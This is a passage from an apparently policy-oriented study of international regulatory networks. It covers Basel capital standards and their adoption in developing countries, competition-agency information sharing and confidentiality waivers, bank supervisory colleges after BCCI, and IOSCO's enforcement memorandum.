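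Members have also adopted most of the framework, albeit late, even though the Committee's decisions don't bind them. In 2014, 12 of the EU's 14 components and 11 of the 13 American ones were already compliant or largely compliant. By 2020, every member had the main capital and liquidity rules in force. Three quarters had published all the final Basel III rules by September 2026, and the Committee expects almost all of them to be in effect by the middle of 2027.

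But a count of components gives each one equal weight, and the exceptions were concentrated where domestic banks, companies or governments stood to gain. The argument that small banks need simpler rules also does not justify the EU's 2014 exemptions, which applied to all banks. According to Bruegel's analysis, the EU could have limited them to small and mid-sized banks without breaching Basel. Bowman called the new American proposal modestly different, but Barr, who cast the only vote against it at the Federal Reserve, counted "over 20 material downward deviations" in the text.

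An outside review could settle much of that dispute, but it will come late. Under the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025), the British capital rules will be graded at the end of 2028, and the European and American ones in the second quarter of 2029. A member that has not published its final rules by 1 January 2028 will temporarily be graded "non-compliant" by default. Until then, a member can remain ungraded despite having missed the 2023 deadline.

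## Case studies of who writes the rules and why poorer states adopt them

American delays matter so much to the Basel Committee partly because American and British officials wrote the first version of its capital standard. Case studies, which use documents and interviews to follow one negotiation or one country closely, show how they did it and how other countries joined. The case studies also help explain why many poorer countries have adopted standards they had no part in writing.

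### The capital deal of 1987

In late 1986 American and British bank supervisors began three months of talks in Washington and London. On 8 January 1987 they announced a common way of measuring whether a bank has enough capital. The Bank of England's notice, *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), describes the agreement as a response to international banks, which wanted countries to supervise them in more similar ways.

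The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) sets out the terms. A supervisor adds up a bank's "primary capital", the funds that can absorb losses while the bank stays in business, then gives each of the bank's assets one of five weights, from 0% to 100%, according to its risk. Cash counts at 0%, a short-term loan to another bank at 25%, and a loan to an ordinary company at 100%. A bank with 100 of each has total assets of 300 but risk-weighted assets of 0 + 25 + 100 = 125, and supervisors compare its capital with the 125.

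Britain and the United States could fit the text to their own institutions. Britain gave government-guaranteed loans for exports and shipbuilding a risk weight of 0%, while the United States gave comparable guaranteed loans a weight of 25%. Short-term loans to London's discount houses, specialist firms that traded in short-term debt, had a weight of 10%. A footnote set out two American agencies' objection to the treatment of government bonds. Supervisors in other countries could not shape the text in these ways. The two countries consulted banks and others at home, and hoped their approach would provide "a basis which other countries can follow".

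By the end of 1987 the Basel Committee's members, including Japan, had agreed on a shared standard, which the Committee issued as Basel I in 1988. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones, ed., 2020) describes the final version, which also sorted assets into five classes and required capital of at least 8% of their weighted total. A company loan of 100 therefore needed capital of 8, and a home mortgage of 100, weighted at 50%, needed 4. The 1987 proposal had no separate class for mortgages, so they would have counted at 100%. The text therefore changed as more countries joined, though American and British lenders could also have pressed for this change during the consultation.

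### Two readings of the Basel accord

Scholars disagree about the purpose of the accord. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein argues that it provided a common good. Governments want safe banks, but they also want their banks to win business abroad. If one country requires its banks to hold more capital, their loans become more expensive and they lose customers to foreign rivals. Each government therefore has a reason to relax its rules, and all of them end up with weaker banks. A shared minimum removes that reason. In Kapstein's account, central bankers came to agree on the danger after the debt crisis of the early 1980s, and the United States and Britain took the lead.

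Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the Basel Accord offered no joint gains and that American policymakers, for domestic reasons, used it to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes a similar argument. Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, but the banks complained that differences in national rules already gave Japanese competitors an advantage. Congress then linked the increase to an international agreement so that Japanese banks would bear the cost too.

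Japan had little reason to sign as long as refusing left everything as it was. Oatley and Nabors write that countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to remove the option of keeping things as they were. The US deal with Britain probably did much to remove it, because the deal put New York and London under one rule. A foreign bank that wanted to do business in both cities could no longer assume that meeting its home rules would be enough. In the earlier game between a large and a small agency, the large one gained by choosing first. Here the large one also made refusing worse for the others.

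Powerful states lead in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether Japan gained anything. The Bank of England's notice is consistent with either one, since banks that ask for similar rules everywhere may want stability or may want to handicap their rivals. Jones cites research that describes Japan's compliance with the accord between 1998 and 2003 as cosmetic. Japan may have complied this way because it had gained little, or because it was in a banking crisis at the time. Redistribution does not explain why more than 100 countries later adopted the standard, since few of them had banks that competed with American ones.

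### The founding and leadership of the ICN

The EU wanted competition rules in the World Trade Organization (WTO), where one member can bring a case against another. American officials did not want trade negotiators to write antitrust rules or trade panels to judge how agencies applied them. In 2000 an advisory committee to the US Justice Department proposed a forum for competition agencies instead, and in October 2001 agencies from fourteen jurisdictions, including Mexico, South Africa and Zambia, launched the International Competition Network (ICN).

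The European Commission also helped found the ICN, so the EU could take part in the network while still pressing for a treaty. The WTO's members dropped competition from their trade negotiations in 2004, after many developing countries had opposed including it. The American design prevailed because the ICN needed only willing agencies, while a treaty needed the consent of all those governments.

This outcome partly fits Drezner's account, in which great powers move to a smaller club when small states block a decision. But the ICN admitted any competition agency that wanted to join and was soon no longer small. Developing countries that had resisted binding rules also had little reason to object to a network that could not bind them.

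American officials such as Coppola held important posts in the early years. The International Competition Network's *Statement of Achievements 2025/2026* (2026) shows how much the leadership has changed. Andrea Marván, the head of Mexico's competition authority, chairs the steering group. Each of the five working groups has four co-chairs, and none of the twenty is American. The co-chairs include Egypt for advocacy, South Africa for agency effectiveness, India for cartels and Mauritius for mergers.

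The steering group is also more mixed than the Basel Committee. The International Competition Network's list of the group's members shows that the United States has two of the 22 seats, one for each of its antitrust agencies. Kenya, Egypt, India and the Philippines have one each. No low-income country has a seat.

A co-chair can choose subjects and organise work on them. In 2025–26 Egypt's authority led a survey and a report on how to limit government measures that distort competition, such as laws that favour certain firms. Mauritius hosted the merger workshop, which drew about 100 participants. But the British authority led that year's revision of the recommended practices on firms about to leave the market. A list of posts and projects also cannot show whether large agencies learned from smaller ones, as Slaughter would expect them to.

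### The Basel Committee's enlargement

The Basel Committee took much longer to admit developing countries. Until 2009, its members all came from a dozen or so rich countries. After the financial crisis, it admitted regulators from the large developing countries in the G20, including Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. When Jones wrote, India and Indonesia were the only members among the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries.

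The new members seem to have changed the standards very little. According to Jones, regulators from emerging economies take less part in the Committee's work than those from rich countries, who have more staff and have known one another for longer. In 2012 the Committee set up a task force to make its rules simpler, but it ignored the problems developing countries had in applying them. Regulators from these countries also complained that parts of Basel III were too complex, and Jones reports that the Committee did not address their concerns. The Committee did give complexity some attention in 2017, when it consulted on a simplified alternative to its market-risk rules.

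The enlargement had a clearer effect on the new members' own rules than on Basel III. These countries adopted the standards and accepted RCAP reviews, in which several have earned top grades. They may also have kept provisions out of Basel III, but nobody can observe what the old members would have written alone.

Other financial bodies also widened consultation more readily than membership. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, set up six regional groups where members and non-members could exchange views. Regulators told Jones's team that these groups mostly dealt with problems in applying the rules and had no real influence on how the rules were designed. The Board also considered letting each member represent several countries, as at the IMF, but rejected the idea in 2014 because it would make discussions "more rigid".

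### Eleven unlikely adopters

Jones and the other contributors studied countries that seemed unlikely to adopt Basel II and III because they had small banks and few supervisors. They interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts. The eleven cases are ten single countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a central bank. The number of cases using any of the newer components rose from three in 2015 to ten by January 2019.

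The researchers sorted the cases by who had driven the decision and whether the authorities enforced the rules.

| Who drove the decision, and the result | Cases, with components adopted by January 2019 (out of 18) |
|---|---|
| Politicians, who adopted | Pakistan 14, Rwanda 10, Ghana 8 |
| The IMF, through a regional central bank that adopted | West African union 10 |
| Regulators, who adopted | Tanzania 8, Kenya 7, Bolivia 5 |
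| Regulators, who adopted mostly on paper | Nigeria 6 |
| Politicians, who adopted mostly on paper | Angola 5, Vietnam 3 |
| Politicians, who refused | Ethiopia 0 |

In Ghana, adoption of the Basel standards depended on which party was in power. The New Patriotic Party wanted the country to become a financial centre for West Africa, and it moved towards the standards when in office. Its rival, the National Democratic Congress, cared more about directing loans to productive industries and supporting Ghanaian banks, and did not make the standards a priority. After the New Patriotic Party returned to power in 2017, it adopted major parts of Basel II and III as part of a radical reform of the banks. This is some of the book's best evidence, because it allows a comparison of the same country under two governments. But the comparison covers only a few changes of government, and the standards were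 also changing.

The West African union is the one case where an international lender was a main force behind adoption. After many years under Basel I, the union adopted rules based on Basel II and III in 2016 and began to apply them in 2018, with strong encouragement from the IMF. The regional central bank had close ties to the IMF, and because it answered to eight governments, it was fairly well protected from pressure by any one of them. Those governments and their banks took little part in the reform, which made the new rules harder to enforce.

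Kenya's central bank, which is highly independent and well connected abroad, led adoption. Politicians supported it from 2003 because they wanted to attract investors, and most banks had little reason to object because they already held enough capital. The regulators still chose carefully, leaving out the most complex parts. The 2015 survey of regulators credited Kenya with nine of 22 components, while the case study counted seven of 18 in 2019. The two lists differ, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean Kenya repealed anything, but the gap is another reason to be cautious about small differences between countries' scores.

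Regulators were generally more selective than politicians. They knew how much work the Basel rules would create, and where they led the process they tended to adopt fewer of the complex parts. Bolivia is an exception, because its regulators wrote very ambitious Basel rules into a 2013 law. Politicians added measures to the same law that let the government steer lending, and Bolivia had adopted only five Basel components by 2019.

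### Adoption on paper in Angola and Nigeria

The chapter on Angola is titled "For the English to see", a Portuguese expression for something done for show. Angola's banks had lent to political insiders, often without collateral, which helped keep the government's supporters loyal. Strict supervision would have threatened this lending. But the banks also needed foreign banks to handle their international payments, which the country's elite used to move oil money abroad. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and a fall in oil prices from 2014, Angola could no longer risk looking badly regulated. The authorities issued new rules in line with international standards, but either did not put them into effect or did not enforce them.

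Nigeria's regulators had better motives but reached a similar result. They wanted Basel II because several Nigerian banks had grown large and were operating across borders, and they thought it would help control the risks. Strict enforcement would also have exposed weak domestic banks that provided jobs and credit. Closing those banks would have angered politicians and might have frightened depositors at other banks. The regulators therefore moved slowly and were lenient with the weak banks.

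Nigeria had six components and Angola five, so their conformity scores would be almost identical. Yet more training might help Nigeria's supervisors deal with weak banks, while in Angola the obstacle was that powerful people benefited from weak supervision. The game in the earlier section suggested that a state pretending to apply a rule could be led to use it if the help it received was worth more than what it would lose by applying the rule. In Angola that loss would have included a way to reward political allies, which a donor of technical assistance could not easily make up for.

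### Refusal in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's central bank considered Basel II during an internal reorganisation in 2009 and decided against it. It kept the 8% minimum capital ratio from Basel I, which Ethiopia had written into law in 1994. It also used a shorter list of risk weights, because many of the assets on the Basel list, such as mortgages and municipal bonds, did not exist in the Ethiopian banking system.

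The main reason, according to Toni Weis, the political scientist who wrote the chapter, was that the government wanted to control credit. It hoped to copy South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments had directed bank loans to chosen industries. One state-owned bank held about two-thirds of Ethiopia's banking assets, and the law kept foreign banks out. From 2011, private banks also had to put an amount equal to 27% of their new lending into five-year central bank bills that paid 3% interest, well below inflation. Under the Basel Committee's principles, this kind of government direction is an obstacle to good supervision.

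None of the groups that pushed for Basel elsewhere did so in Ethiopia. Private banks protested the bills they had to buy but obeyed, perhaps because they were all profitable and the ban on foreign banks protected them. IMF officials did not press for Basel II or III, which they thought a poor fit. The regulators had few ties to colleagues abroad. Weis looked at the online profiles of 126 current and former central bank staff and found that only five had studied outside Ethiopia.

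Meles Zenawi, prime minister until 2012, defended the closed banking system partly on the grounds that Ethiopia could not regulate large foreign banks. Shortly before his death, he told a conference that even its best officials did not understand the instruments those banks used. The closed system did not obviously make Ethiopia's banks less safe. Their average capital ratio was between 15% and 20%, about twice the Basel minimum, although this ratio depends on how honestly banks report their bad loans.

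Even Ethiopia adopted some foreign standards. In 2010 its central bank issued risk guidelines that copied some passages from Basel Committee documents word for word. At least one private bank tracked a Basel III liquidity measure without being required to. Ethiopia also passed a law against money laundering in 2009 and began to work with the Financial Action Task Force. It was on the group's public list of countries with weak controls from 2010 to 2014 and returned to it in 2017 because it had not applied the rules effectively. So where refusal had visible consequences, Ethiopia passed the law before putting it into practice, as Angola had done with its banking rules.

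Rwanda shows that a government's wish to lead development does not by itself explain a refusal to adopt Basel standards. Observers often call both Rwanda and Ethiopia developmental states, meaning that the government directs much of the effort to industrialise. But Rwanda's leaders wanted an economy based on services, with Kigali as a financial centre, and in 2015 they committed to adopting Basel II and III quickly. Ethiopia's leaders wanted factories and used the banks to pay for them.

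### Why the label was worth having

Jones found that concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adoption. Reputation was more important. In January 2016, three days after economic sanctions on Iran ended, the head of its central bank announced that the country would move quickly to the latest Basel standards. The announcement was meant for foreign companies that were interested in Iran but worried about its banks.

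Politicians, banks and regulators each had their own reasons to favour adopting international banking standards. Politicians in countries such as Ghana and Rwanda wanted to show investors that their financial sector was up to date. Banks that wanted to open branches abroad needed to reassure foreign regulators, who could not easily judge how well a little-known country supervised its banks. Regulators dealt with colleagues who already used the standards, and some took professional pride in adopting them. Many senior officials had also worked at the IMF or the World Bank. These institutions rarely told countries to adopt all the standards, but their training encouraged officials to see them as best practice.

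A reputation for following the rules can be a poor guide to how well a country supervises its banks. If foreign investors' trust is worth more to a government than the effort of issuing the rules, countries with good supervision and countries with none will both issue them, and investors will learn nothing about either country's banks. Adopting the rules may still be worthwhile, because once most countries have done so, investors may wonder what is wrong with a country that has not. A regulator may therefore adopt a standard it considers useless at home, even when it suspects that other countries are only pretending to follow it.

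The standards were often useless for poorer countries, or at least a poor fit. A clerk could work out a bank's capital requirement by hand under Basel I, but for a large bank under Basel II the same task can take more than 200 million calculations. Credit to private borrowers averaged 143% of GDP in high-income countries between 2013 and 2017, and 18% in low-income ones. Many banks in poorer countries also take too few risks. In 21 African countries in 2017, banks held an average of 21% of their assets in government debt, which is easier than lending to firms. Basel's rules barely address that problem, or sudden outflows of foreign capital, which Jones considers a larger threat to these countries.

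Many of the Basel Committee's own members apply the full standards only to their biggest banks, often those with more than $20 billion or $30 billion in assets. Some African countries' entire financial systems hold less than $1 billion. Yet many developing countries were applying the newer standards to all their commercial banks, and Jones found their regulators less bold about changing the rules than regulators in member countries. This makes sense if the Basel label matters more to a country that investors do not yet trust. Applying the newer standards so widely also runs against the 2011 advice of the IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which told countries with few supervisors to deal with the Core Principles first and to adopt the advanced capital standards only at a suitable pace.

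Jones and Zeitz had found that countries adopted more of the Basel standards when their banks operated abroad, but banks were rarely the main force in the eleven case studies. Jones attributes this to the choice of countries, where few banks had yet expanded abroad. In Pakistan, politicians and regulators led at first, and the banks pressed for Basel III only after they had expanded into foreign markets. Foreign-owned banks did not push for the standards either, although the researchers had expected them to. They adapted to local conditions and viewed regulation much as domestic banks did.

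### The limits of eleven cases

Interviews and documents can reveal motives that a survey would miss. In Angola, for example, a count of published rules would show five steps towards Basel but not the reasons for them. One case can also disprove a general claim. Ethiopia shows that contact with the IMF is not enough to make a country adopt Basel standards, and Ghana shows that a country's position can change when its government does.

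The eleven cases cannot show how common each motive is among developing countries, because the researchers did not choose them at random and counted the eight countries of the West African union as one case. The cases also cannot show how much each motive matters. Jones lists four pressures towards Basel and four against it. If each is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. The researchers also built their explanation partly from these cases, so its good fit with them is not an independent test. A proper test would apply the same scheme to other countries and check whether it predicts what they did.

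The researchers promised their interviewees anonymity, which made frank answers more likely but stops anyone else from checking them. Central bankers also have a reason to describe a decision as their country's own choice, even if an IMF official insisted on it. Jones concludes that coercion was a significant force only in the West African union and Angola, but there could be other cases.

The study also had a short period in which to distinguish real adoption from adoption on paper. Its count stops in January 2019, but Tanzania began to adopt its own selection of rules in 2017 and the West African union began to apply its rules in 2018. Researchers had little time to see whether supervisors enforced the rules once the first banks broke them. Some countries listed as genuine adopters could since have become adopters on paper, like Angola and Nigeria, and some paper adopters could have begun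 to enforce the rules.

### Proportionate rules and a voice for poorer states

Poorer countries that ignore the Basel standards could lose the trust of investors and foreign regulators, so Jones does not advise it. Regulators can instead adopt only the parts they need and adapt them. The Philippines, for example, changed the risk weights on loans to small and medium-sized firms so that its banks would not stop lending to them. A country can also apply the Basel rules only to banks that work across borders and write simpler, though not necessarily more lenient, rules for the rest.

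This approach leaves the hardest work to the regulators with the fewest staff, who must go through a long rulebook and decide what to change. Jones therefore argues that the Basel Committee should make its standards proportionate from the start, with simpler versions for simpler banking systems. The Committee would assess the effects on developing countries before finishing a rule, and would consider access to credit as well as stability. The main objection is that a simpler option could become a loophole, which European governments, for example, might use for banks that compete internationally. The Committee could limit the option by bank size and foreign business, though members would then argue about the limits.

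Jones also wants poorer countries to have more say in the standards. The most ambitious plan would give them shared seats on a governing board, as at the IMF, but the Financial Stability Board has already rejected a similar proposal. Smaller steps include adding more poor countries to the Basel Committee's consultative group and forming a club where their regulators could work out common proposals. Regulators from rich countries already have such clubs, and Jones gives the example of the G30, an invitation-only group of senior officials, bankers and academics. A club for poorer countries would cost little and need nobody's permission, but it would still have to persuade the Committee to accept its proposals.

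Jones finds that poorer countries have few other ways to show that they supervise their banks well, which suggests a different remedy. If investors trusted another signal, regulators would have less reason to adopt rules they do not need. Published assessments against the Core Principles could be that signal. The principles ask for suitable capital rules and require the Basel minimum only for international banks, so a country could earn good marks while still using Basel I at home. But investors would have to read the assessments, and governments would have to allow them. Ethiopia, for example, had never asked the IMF and World Bank for the broader review that includes one.

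By 2026 these ideas had received a partial response. In 2019 IMF economists published a paper on how developing economies could move from Basel I to Basel III in stages. In July 2022 the Basel Committee issued advice on proportionality, for authorities that want to fit its standards to their own banks. Both make it easier to alter the rules after the Committee has written them, but Jones wanted to spare the poorest regulators that task. The Committee has still not admitted any low-income country.

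## Records of information sharing between agencies

A small agency with little say over the rules can still gain from a network if other members tell it things it could not find out alone. Their willingness to share depends on the kind of information. General know-how includes how to search a company's computers or write merger guidelines. Case facts concern one investigation but reveal no company's secrets. They include whether an authority has opened a case, when it expects to decide and what harm it suspects. Firm secrets are information that companies hand over in confidence or under legal compulsion, such as their prices, customers or, for a bank, bad loans.

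Agencies share know-how more easily than other information, because no law forbids officials to explain a technique and they lose nothing by doing so. The International Competition Network counted more than 130 people at a March 2026 webinar on handling informants, where officials from Zambia spoke alongside colleagues from the United States, Hungary, Ireland and Israel. Nobody had to negotiate for the advice, though attendance figures do not show whether anyone used it.

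Sharing case facts requires more care but usually no new law. Under the guidance in ICN's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange* (2019), officials reviewing the same merger can tell one another how they define the market, which economic models they are using and what customers generally think of the deal, as long as they do not identify the customers. They can discuss which remedies might solve a problem, but not whether the companies have offered one. However, in some countries an agency that passes its internal analysis to a foreign colleague may lose the right to withhold it from the public, though many think this does not happen when both agencies are reviewing the same deal.

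### How a confidentiality waiver works

Companies' confidential information is harder to share because the law usually forbids it. For example, the American and Brazilian authorities might both review a planned merger between two makers of medical scanners. Each authority would collect the companies' emails and sales data but could not show them to the other without a confidentiality waiver, which is a company's written permission to share its information.

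The *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* (2015), from the two American antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, explains the procedure. An agency asks for a waiver or the company offers one, preferably early in the review. The company normally signs a separate waiver for each authority, naming the foreign agencies that may receive its information. The two teams then talk, but only sometimes look at each other's documents. In the example, the American team could now tell the Brazilian team what the companies' emails reveal about their pricing plans, and the two could work out whether selling one factory would satisfy both. The American agencies protect what they receive as if the company had given it to them directly. When they close a case, they return the documents on request or destroy them, with a few exceptions.

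A company may refuse to sign, and the American agencies promise that refusing will not prejudice the outcome. They also warn that it may affect the timing and make inconsistent decisions more likely. The scanner makers have a good reason to sign, because they might otherwise have to sell one factory to satisfy American regulators and another to satisfy Brazilian regulators.

ICN's *Model Confidentiality Waiver for mergers* (2005) offers members a standard text. Under the *ICN Model Waiver Form*, a company lets one agency's staff share the company's documents, statements and data with another agency, along with the first agency's analyses of them. A standard form should help small agencies most, since they have few lawyers to draft their own. However, the joint OECD/ICN survey (2021) found that 43 agencies could use waivers in 2019, of which 25 actively sought them and 15 used a standard form.

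Waivers are weak because they depend on consent. Merging companies have reason to consent because they want a quick decision, but a company suspected of abusing its market power gains little by helping a second authority build a case. Cartel members who have confessed in return for lighter treatment may sign, but one agency in the survey feared that firms would stop confessing if they knew other countries would find out. An AI institute that tests an unreleased model by agreement with the developer would probably need similar permission before sharing its findings.

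### How often competition authorities cooperate

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the ICN jointly surveyed competition authorities in 2012 and 2019, with 62 replying in 2019. The table gives the percentage that had ever shared each kind of information with authorities outside their own regional network, in cases where cooperation was feasible. Between 40 and 47 agencies answered each question.

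| Share of agencies that ever shared… | Mergers | Cartels | Abuse by dominant firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| public information | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| the progress of the investigation | 81% | 77% | 70% |
| their theory of the harm | 83% | 73% | 65% |
| firm secrets, with a waiver | 67% | 51% | 33% |
| firm secrets, without a waiver | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Agencies share case facts almost as readily as public information. They share firm secrets mainly when a company permits it through a waiver, which happens most in mergers. Inside regional networks, however, about 60% of agencies had shared firm secrets without a waiver. Most of these agencies belonged to the EU or to an alliance of Nordic authorities, whose agreements allow it. Outside regional networks, the figure was 5 or 10%. Regional partners also know each other better, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

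Cooperation outside regional networks has spread. The share of agencies with no experience of it fell from 31% in 2007–12 to 9% in 2012–18. The share that had cooperated on more than five cases hardly changed (33% and then 35%), so most of the growth came from agencies with only a few cases. The earlier figures are uncertain, though, because OECD (2013) found that only 52% of respondents to the earlier survey had any such experience, and that most agencies kept no systematic records and had estimated their answers.

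The survey also contains little information about the agencies that probably cooperate least. All 54 authorities that take part in the OECD's competition committee replied, but only eight of the roughly 75 other ICN members did. About four of the 62 replies (6%) came from African agencies.

### The obstacles agencies name

When the OECD and the ICN asked what limits cooperation, agencies rated legal limits the most important. Of the 33 that rated them, 61% called their importance high and none called it low. The lack of a waiver was rated highly important by 45%, a partner's unwillingness to cooperate by 39%, and a lack of trust by 30%. More than three quarters said that the last two problems came up seldom or never. Among the agencies that replied, an unwilling partner was therefore a serious but rare obstacle.

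Even close neighbours can lack the legal powers to help each other investigate. In August 2016 Norway's competition authority asked Denmark's for help with a case involving a company in Denmark. Because Norway is outside the EU, EU rules did not allow Danish officials to inspect the company on its behalf. The Nordic agreement let the two authorities exchange confidential information but did not cover inspections either, so Norway could only ask the company to provide information voluntarily. The Nordic authorities revised their agreement in 2017 to fill this gap.

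A few countries, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, have laws that let the competition authority pass on a firm's secrets without its consent in limited circumstances. In 2014 the OECD recommended that governments consider adopting such laws. Six agencies reported in 2012 that they could share secrets without a waiver from the firm outside a regional network, and seven reported this in 2019. Governments found it much easier to sign general cooperation agreements, and signed more than 45 new ones between two countries from 2012 to 2019. Because few of these allow the exchange of secrets, the number signed is a poor guide to what agencies can do, as with the Basel standards. Agencies also used these agreements less often than waivers or national laws.

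Cooperation is also a heavier burden for small agencies. More than half of the agencies that answered named staff and other resources as one of the main costs, and some smaller ones found it hard to budget for cases they could not foresee. One agency said its five-person international unit had to spend much of its time translating. Agencies also prefer partners they already know, which a new agency does not yet have. About half of those that answered a question on first-time partners expected more difficulty with them because, for example, they would not know whom to call or how the other country treats confidential information. The ICN is trying to reduce some of these burdens with a checklist of good practices and hypothetical cases, which members were due to discuss in Manila in May 2026.

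### BCCI and the rules that followed

A bank supervisor may need confidential information from another country to do its basic job, because a bank can hide its losses abroad. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) did so for years. The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded it in 1972, and it grew to operate in about 70 countries, many of them poor. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its real headquarters was in London. Until 1987 different firms audited the two banks, so neither auditor saw the whole group.

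Luxembourg, where BCCI had its legal base, was the bank's home supervisor. But BCCI did almost all its business in other countries, whose authorities were its host supervisors. In the late 1980s several of these supervisors formed a group, called a college, to share what they knew. No member had the means to examine the entire bank, and they relied heavily on what its managers and auditors told them. In June 1991 the auditors Price Waterhouse gave the Bank of England a report describing fraud on a huge scale, and on 5 July regulators in several countries closed the bank.

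The judge Thomas Bingham, who led the official British inquiry, concluded in 1992 that the Bank of England had not pursued the truth about BCCI rigorously enough. The collapse therefore reflected poor investigation as well as poor information sharing, and better sharing between supervisors would have helped only if one of them had uncovered the facts.

The Basel Committee responded in July 1992 with four minimum standards. One home supervisor should oversee each entire international banking group. Both home and host should approve a bank's new foreign office before it opens. The home supervisor should have the right to collect information from the bank's offices abroad. If a host finds that a bank falls short of these standards, it may restrict the bank or keep it out. This last power gives even a small host leverage, because a foreign bank that wants to enter its market needs a home supervisor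 that can do its job. But a country that has few banks and wants more has reason not to use this power. In 1995 the EU widened the range of bodies with which its supervisors could share confidential information and required auditors to report serious problems to them.

### Supervisory colleges and small hosts

The home supervisor of a large international bank now convenes a supervisory college, a standing group in which it and host supervisors discuss that bank. In the survey behind the Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017), supervisors reported that information sharing had improved since 2015, and most home supervisors reported that their colleges assessed the bank's risks together in some form.

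Many banks have a core college for the most important hosts, a universal college for a much wider group, and sometimes a regional one. The core college receives the most information and the universal college the least. Home supervisors generally discuss their detailed assessments of the bank in the core college, and less often elsewhere. How much a host learns therefore depends heavily on which colleges it belongs to, and the Committee found that hosts needed a clearer understanding of the conditions for joining.

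A small host is likely to be outside the core because its subsidiary is a minor part of the banking group, however much the host depends on it. Suppose a subsidiary holds 1% of a group's assets and 40% of a small country's deposits. The home supervisor has little reason to spend time on it, but its failure would be a national crisis for the host. If the whole group gets into trouble, the home supervisor also has a reason not to tell the host, which might stop the subsidiary from sending money to its parent. The host may in turn hide the subsidiary's problems for fear that the parent will withdraw. According to D'Hulster's *Cross-border banking supervision* (2012), the financial crisis confirmed that supervisors ignore how their decisions affect stability in other countries, and exposed the risks to hosts whose financial systems are dominated by foreign banks.

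In the Basel Committee's survey, home supervisors rated supervisory colleges more favourably than hosts did, especially on preparing for a crisis. Most hosts described their own contribution to crisis discussions as limited or non-existent. Supervisors usually promise confidentiality in a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, and they hesitate to answer requests that lack a clear justification. The Committee surveyed only its own members, so these hosts are mostly large or rich countries. Kenya and other hosts outside the Committee probably fare worse. The Vienna Initiative, a forum for banks, supervisors and international lenders in emerging Europe, points out that some supervisors have no seat in the colleges.

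Colleges may still make some banks safer. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) reports a study by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner that found an association between closer supervisory cooperation and greater bank stability, but only among smaller cross-border banks. The greater stability reflected less risky assets rather than more capital, which makes sense because a distant supervisor finds it harder to judge a loan than to measure capital. Cooperation was also associated with more stability where home and host supervision was stricter and better information was available. A host with few skilled supervisors may therefore benefit less from belonging to a college. The study shows only an association, and countries that cooperate more may also supervise better in other ways.

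### The data hub on the largest banks

A supervisory college looks at one bank at a time, so it can miss a danger that several banks share. If one large bank fails, supervisors need to know how much the others have lent to it. Since 2013 the Bank for International Settlements has run an international data hub for this purpose. Home supervisors of the world's most important banks collect figures from those banks, including each bank's largest exposures to other institutions, and send these to the hub. Its staff combine the figures and return reports to the supervisors. The hub later added data on who funds the banks and on their exposures by country and type of borrower.

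The supervisors that contribute data to the hub also control access to the data. They see figures on named banks under a confidentiality agreement, while bodies such as the International Monetary Fund have had to negotiate for less detailed figures. Kenya's central bank has no data to contribute because none of the banks the hub was built to monitor has its headquarters in Kenya. One of those banks, the British bank Standard Chartered, has a Kenyan subsidiary, but Kenya has to rely on its relations with the British supervisor for information on the parent.

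### The securities regulators' entrance test

Securities regulators instead use a multilateral memorandum of understanding, drawn up in 2002 by their worldwide association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Any signatory can ask any other for evidence. If a regulator notices that someone used a foreign account to buy a company's shares just before a takeover, it can ask the regulator in that country for the account records and the name of the real owner. The memorandum is not a treaty and is not legally binding. But a regulator may sign only after others have examined its country's laws and found that it can legally obtain and share such evidence.

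The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by October 2022, according to IOSCO (2022). Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*, a tenth-anniversary notice, reports 86 signatories at that time, covering more than 94% of the world's securities markets, and 520 requests for help in 2006. The 2022 announcement puts the number of requests at more than 5,500. That must cover only a recent period, because 520 requests a year from 2006 to 2022 would total more than 8,000. These figures do not show how many requests led to a conviction or came from small regulators.

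IOSCO listed full signatories in Appendix A and used Appendix B for members that had failed the examination but had committed to getting the legal powers they still lacked.

Examiners had judged that South Korea and Uruguay needed to make changes, and both later moved from the second list to the first, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*. From 2013 IOSCO also published the names of members that had not signed. A regulator could show its legislature which power it lacked and which countries already had it.

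The screening was probably not the only cause of these changes. Governments competing for investment had their own reasons to pass insider-trading laws and would have wanted to sign in any case. But more than a hundred regulators met IOSCO's entry condition of having laws on sharing confidential information, while in competition law, where the OECD recommended such laws, the number of agencies able to share it rose by one. The subject also helped, because few governments want to protect a foreign fraudster, whereas a cartel or merger case may involve one of their own large companies.

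In 2017 IOSCO introduced an enhanced memorandum, whose signatories can also obtain and share audit papers and telephone and internet records, and compel people to attend interviews, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. IFLR's *Best practice for IOSCO cooperation standards* reports that it had only six signatories early on, against 118 for the original. Kenya's Capital Markets Authority later signed alongside Malaysia and Spain, joining 27 others, according to The Asset. Kenya thus met legal requirements that most signatories of the original memorandum had not yet met.

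### Conditions that recur

Goodwill was enough for agencies to share know-how and case facts, but they regularly shared firms' confidential information only where a statute, a regional agreement or the firm itself allowed it. IOSCO's memorandum worked without being binding because its examiners checked the binding laws it relied on.

Some agencies in the OECD and ICN survey also weighed the burden of helping a foreign authority against the prospect of help in return. The exchange need not be equal. Hong Kong's securities regulator received 136 enforcement-related requests in 2017/18 and made 104, and a regulator in a financial centre can expect to receive more requests than it makes.

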